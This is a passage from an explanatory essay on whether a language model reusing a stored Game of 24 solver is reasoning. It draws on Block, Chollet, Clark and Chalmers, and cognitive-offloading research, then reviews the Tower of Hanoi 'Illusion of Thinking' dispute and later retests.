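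All six comparisons need several runs from the start, in different orders. The number of runs matters more here than the number of puzzles. If GPT-4o found a solver in ten runs out of ten, we could be 95% confident that its chance of finding one is at least 69%, compared with at least 16% after two out of two. We would therefore learn more about how often GPT-4o finds a solver from ten runs of thirty puzzles than from one run of three hundred.

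The last test could also have a result that fits neither column. GPT-4o might read "use brute force" in its old notes and write a new search program for the meetings. The notes would then have helped even though the stored code did not. To find out whether the hundred puzzles had taught it more than those three words, the tester would need another control, with a prompt containing only those words.

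## Does using a stored solver count as reasoning?

Even if someone ran every one of those tests, people could still disagree about whether GPT-4o had reasoned, because they use the word for different things. Suppose that GPT-4o writes its solver during the first puzzle and reuses it until the hundredth. The four acts then divide up like this:

| Act | First puzzle | Hundredth puzzle |
|---|---|---|
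| Finding the method | GPT-4o | Nobody, since memory already holds it |
| Writing the code | GPT-4o | GPT-4o copies it out |
| Recognising that the code fits | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Executing the search | Interpreter | Interpreter |

Some philosophers and researchers judge an answer by the process that produced it. Others treat the model and its tools as one system, and a third group counts only discovery and recognition as reasoning.

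### The process behind the answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. The machine could pass for a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

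Such a list might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build it. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A list like this would be easy to make for the Game of 24, because four numbers from 1 to 13 give only 1,820 different puzzles if we ignore their order. A program that looked up the answers in a file would score 100%, but nobody would say it could do arithmetic.

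GPT-4o's solver gives answers as good as the table's, but it computes them instead of storing them. If we allowed numbers up to 100, there would be 4,421,275 puzzles, and somebody would have to solve the new ones before the table could answer them. The solver would work unchanged. The complaint about the programmers doesn't apply to the solver, because it computes answers that nobody has thought of.

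That doesn't make running the solver intelligent. Block adds in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, without programmers. The machine lacks a certain richness of processing, which he suggests may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. The solver adds, multiplies and compares, but it learns nothing from the expressions it rejects. Block also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. He doubts that this computer would think, even though it would compute a great deal that no table contains.

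Block credits one objection to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that intelligence has to prevent an exponential explosion of search. If we add this to the definition of intelligence, the conversation machine no longer counts as intelligent, because its list grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that anyone who accepts the new definition concedes his point, because it refers to what happens inside the machine. He also thinks that human minds may only postpone the explosion. The stored solver does badly by Newell and Simon's standard, since its search explodes with each extra number.

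Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. We can often tell that a solver lacks intelligence in the same way, without reading its code, by changing a rule of the problem and seeing the solver carry on as before.

In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but he is only passing each one's moves to the other. He read about the trick in a comic book. If he had invented it, he would deserve some credit for ingenuity, though still none for chess. GPT-4o's answers to the later puzzles also depend on a programmer's earlier work, but the programmer was GPT-4o itself. If we judge by process, it deserves credit for finding and writing the solver once, and very little for the answers that followed. Even the credit for the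 solver is uncertain, because solvers for this game are easy to find online and GPT-4o may have recalled one from its training, much as Jones recalled the trick from the comic book.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can produce high skill by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice, so he measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and experience. In his formal scheme, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", which then performs the task.

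This comes close to describing GPT-4o and its solver. The 99% score measures the program's skill. GPT-4o seems to have acquired that skill very efficiently, from one or two puzzles, but we would also have to take into account what it already knew about such solvers, which the score doesn't measure.

### The model and its tools as one system

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, whose players often rotate a falling shape on the screen to see whether it fits. Rotating it with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. They propose that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. The interpreter's search passes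 this test, because we would call it thinking if a person went through thousands of expressions mentally.

Memory is the subject of their other example. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook, which tells him that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Inga simply remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was there even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features of the case:

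- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past. (They aren't sure that this one is necessary.)

GPT-4o's memory has the first two features during the hundred puzzles because the system includes it in every prompt. The 99 recorded uses suggest that it also has the third, although other models have sometimes overruled correct results from their own code. As for the fourth, the curator chose to keep the solver, but calling that choice conscious would be an overstatement.

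Clark and Chalmers take seriously the objection that real cognitive abilities have to be portable. A person brings the same brain to every task but can leave a pocket calculator behind. They reply that the resource has to be reliably available, and ask what we would say if everybody always carried a calculator. They also point out that brains stop working properly at times, as in sleep or drunkenness.

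This reply only weakly supports the case for GPT-4o. The model can rely on its notes for a hundred puzzles, but it starts the next test without them. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less willing to credit Otto with a belief if he had consulted a guidebook once, and notes that last for a single test may be closer to that guidebook. The case would be stronger for an agent that kept the same notes and interpreter for all its work.

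Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while the ink in a notebook has only the meaning that readers give it. This objection is hard to use against GPT-4o's notes without also excluding its chain of thought, because both are text that the model reads in the same way. Adams and Aizawa also argue that being connected to a cognitive process doesn't make something part of it. This seems a better objection to counting the interpreter, which would run anyone's program the same way.

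If we count the whole system, it improved from 10% to 99%. Removing the interpreter would lower the score again, but Clark and Chalmers expect a system to do worse when it loses an external part, just as a person would after losing part of the brain. So the drop wouldn't show that the whole system hadn't reasoned. However, their argument is about where a cognitive process takes place, not whether it is intelligent. Block's doubts about simple processing would apply equally to a brute-force search inside someone's head.

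Psychologists study the same behaviour without deciding where the mind ends. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define offloading as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that it demands less of the mind. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting your head to look at a rotated picture. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* summarises their model, in which people decide whether to offload based on what they believe about their own memory and the aid. They offload less when they expect the aid to be unreliable.

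In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) note that people show systematic biases when choosing between memory and reminders, and that these biases are linked to misjudgements of their own ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice to keep calculating by hand looks similar, though the cause may be different. Knowing when to hand over the work is a skill that accounts for much of the difference between Claude's score and GPT-4o's.

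Offloading can also make people remember less. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet, with the original hidden unless they opened it. Half had to wait two seconds each time they opened it. Those who had to wait relied more on memory and did worse at the copying, but remembered more of the pictures in a surprise test afterwards. In a later experiment, people who had to offload as much as possible almost made up for the loss in memory if they knew a test was coming.

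Grinschgl and colleagues distinguish performance with a technology from the lasting effects of using it. GPT-4o's 99% is an example of the first. Its weights don't change, so neither using the solver nor working through a hundred puzzles by hand would change how well it solves them by hand later. The human experiments are more relevant to training, where models that learned only from solutions with code became much worse at working without tools.

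### Discovery and recognition

Koplow and colleagues describe reasoning as identifying, exploring and evaluating ways to combine reusable operations to solve a problem. By this definition, GPT-4o reasons when it finds that a search through every expression will solve the puzzle, but the interpreter doesn't reason when it carries out the search. (They don't keep to this strictly, since they also write that tools reduce the "effective reasoning depth" a model must handle, which treats execution as reasoning.)

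Over the hundred puzzles, the model therefore makes one discovery, on the first puzzle, and then only has to recognize that the same program applies, which is easy. To score 99% on a hundred puzzles that each needed a different program, a model would have to make about a hundred discoveries.

Using a solver does lose something compared with good play by hand. A practised player who notices the 8 and looks for a way to make 3 discovers something small in every puzzle, even the hundredth, whereas GPT-4o with a solver doesn't. But the solver replaced reasoning that GPT-4o did badly, since it solved only one puzzle in ten by hand.

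Requiring a new discovery each time would also be odd. We don't expect mathematicians to prove Pythagoras's theorem again whenever they use it, though we do expect them to know that it holds only for right-angled triangles. By the same standard, a model could reuse its solver as long as it can detect when the solver no longer applies. If a new rule appeared on puzzle 101, the model would have to detect it and extend the program, which would be another discovery.

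### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple researchers started a public argument over the same question in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave four puzzles to models that write long chains of thought, and didn't let the models use tools. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, moving n discs means moving the top n − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

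Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs (127 or 255 moves), and their scores soon fell to almost zero. Around the same point, their chains of thought became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Scores didn't improve on this puzzle or on Checkers Jumping. The researchers found this striking because devising a solution should take far more computation than following one. The result shows a serious weakness in execution, since giving the models the method should have helped if they had failed because they couldn't find it.

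Compounding errors could produce much of the collapse. A model with 99% accuracy per move would finish 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. To rule out random token sampling as the cause, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and it still collapsed. But a model whose most likely move is sometimes wrong would still fail without that randomness.

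Other results are harder to explain this way. Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with ten discs but before move 50 with twelve. It also failed a version of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people under certain restrictions, that had three pairs of people and took only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

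The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. We can still check its main points independently.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were indeed unsolvable, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most models had failed well before six.

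The argument about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a list for twelve discs takes about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, and one for eight takes only about 2,600. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their lists short to save space, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40, and cutting a list short would leave out later moves, not make an early one wrong. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for the solution in small steps, and it still had trouble at around eight discs.

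Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 discs. That solution has 32,767 moves. The reply reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no figures and admits to too few trials. The result is easy to believe, because the program is very short. In Python it could be:

```python
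def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The three lines at the end correspond to the three stages described above. Lawsen concludes that the models can reason and that the original test mostly measured their ability to type out the answer. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so allowing tools would not show whether the models understand. They compare this to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers. This is a fair objection to treating the program as a discovery, and it also applies to the Game of 24 solver, though GPT-4o at least had to decide for itself that the puzzle needed a program.

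They also ask how a model that can't reliably perform a sequence of steps could write complex code. The circuit experiments by Koplow and colleagues suggest that such a model can write it, since models that almost always failed on deep circuits in text solved nearly all of them with code.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accept the original paper's data but blame the models' failures largely on the test's restrictions. The Decoder reports that in their experiments, models solved harder puzzles with tools than without them. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, found that among models with tools, those that reason at length did better than those that don't, across various levels of difficulty. This is evidence that long chains of thought are useful, perhaps for deciding what to program, but it doesn't show that models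 can carry out the moves themselves.

Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why we should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. He would rather assess the whole agent, as Clark and Chalmers might. Shojaee and colleagues want to know what happens inside the model, which is closer to Block's concern. Neither side's experiments can settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept that 2025 models wrote the program easily but made mistakes in the list.

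Retests in 2026 have mostly confirmed that models fail when they execute long procedures in text, but the length at which they fail varies widely. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on nine tasks and finds that they get furthest on recursive ones, such as the Tower of Hanoi. They fail earlier on Checkers Jumping, Rubik's Cube and puzzles with many constraints. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that models start to fail at roughly 19 to 31 steps on tasks in which one wrong step ruins the answer. This range can't be a general limit, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already made over a hundred correct Hanoi moves in a row. Pushkin and Abbé argue that models can execute long sequences reliably only if the task is split up, as in the million-move run, which used a separate model call for each move.

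The argument for counting the use of a program as reasoning is also stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for the Game of 24. A player who knows the Hanoi method never has to choose between moves, so the interpreter only writes out the list of moves, and Lawsen's comparison with typing is reasonable. In the Game of 24, a player does have to choose between moves, and the solver takes over that task too.
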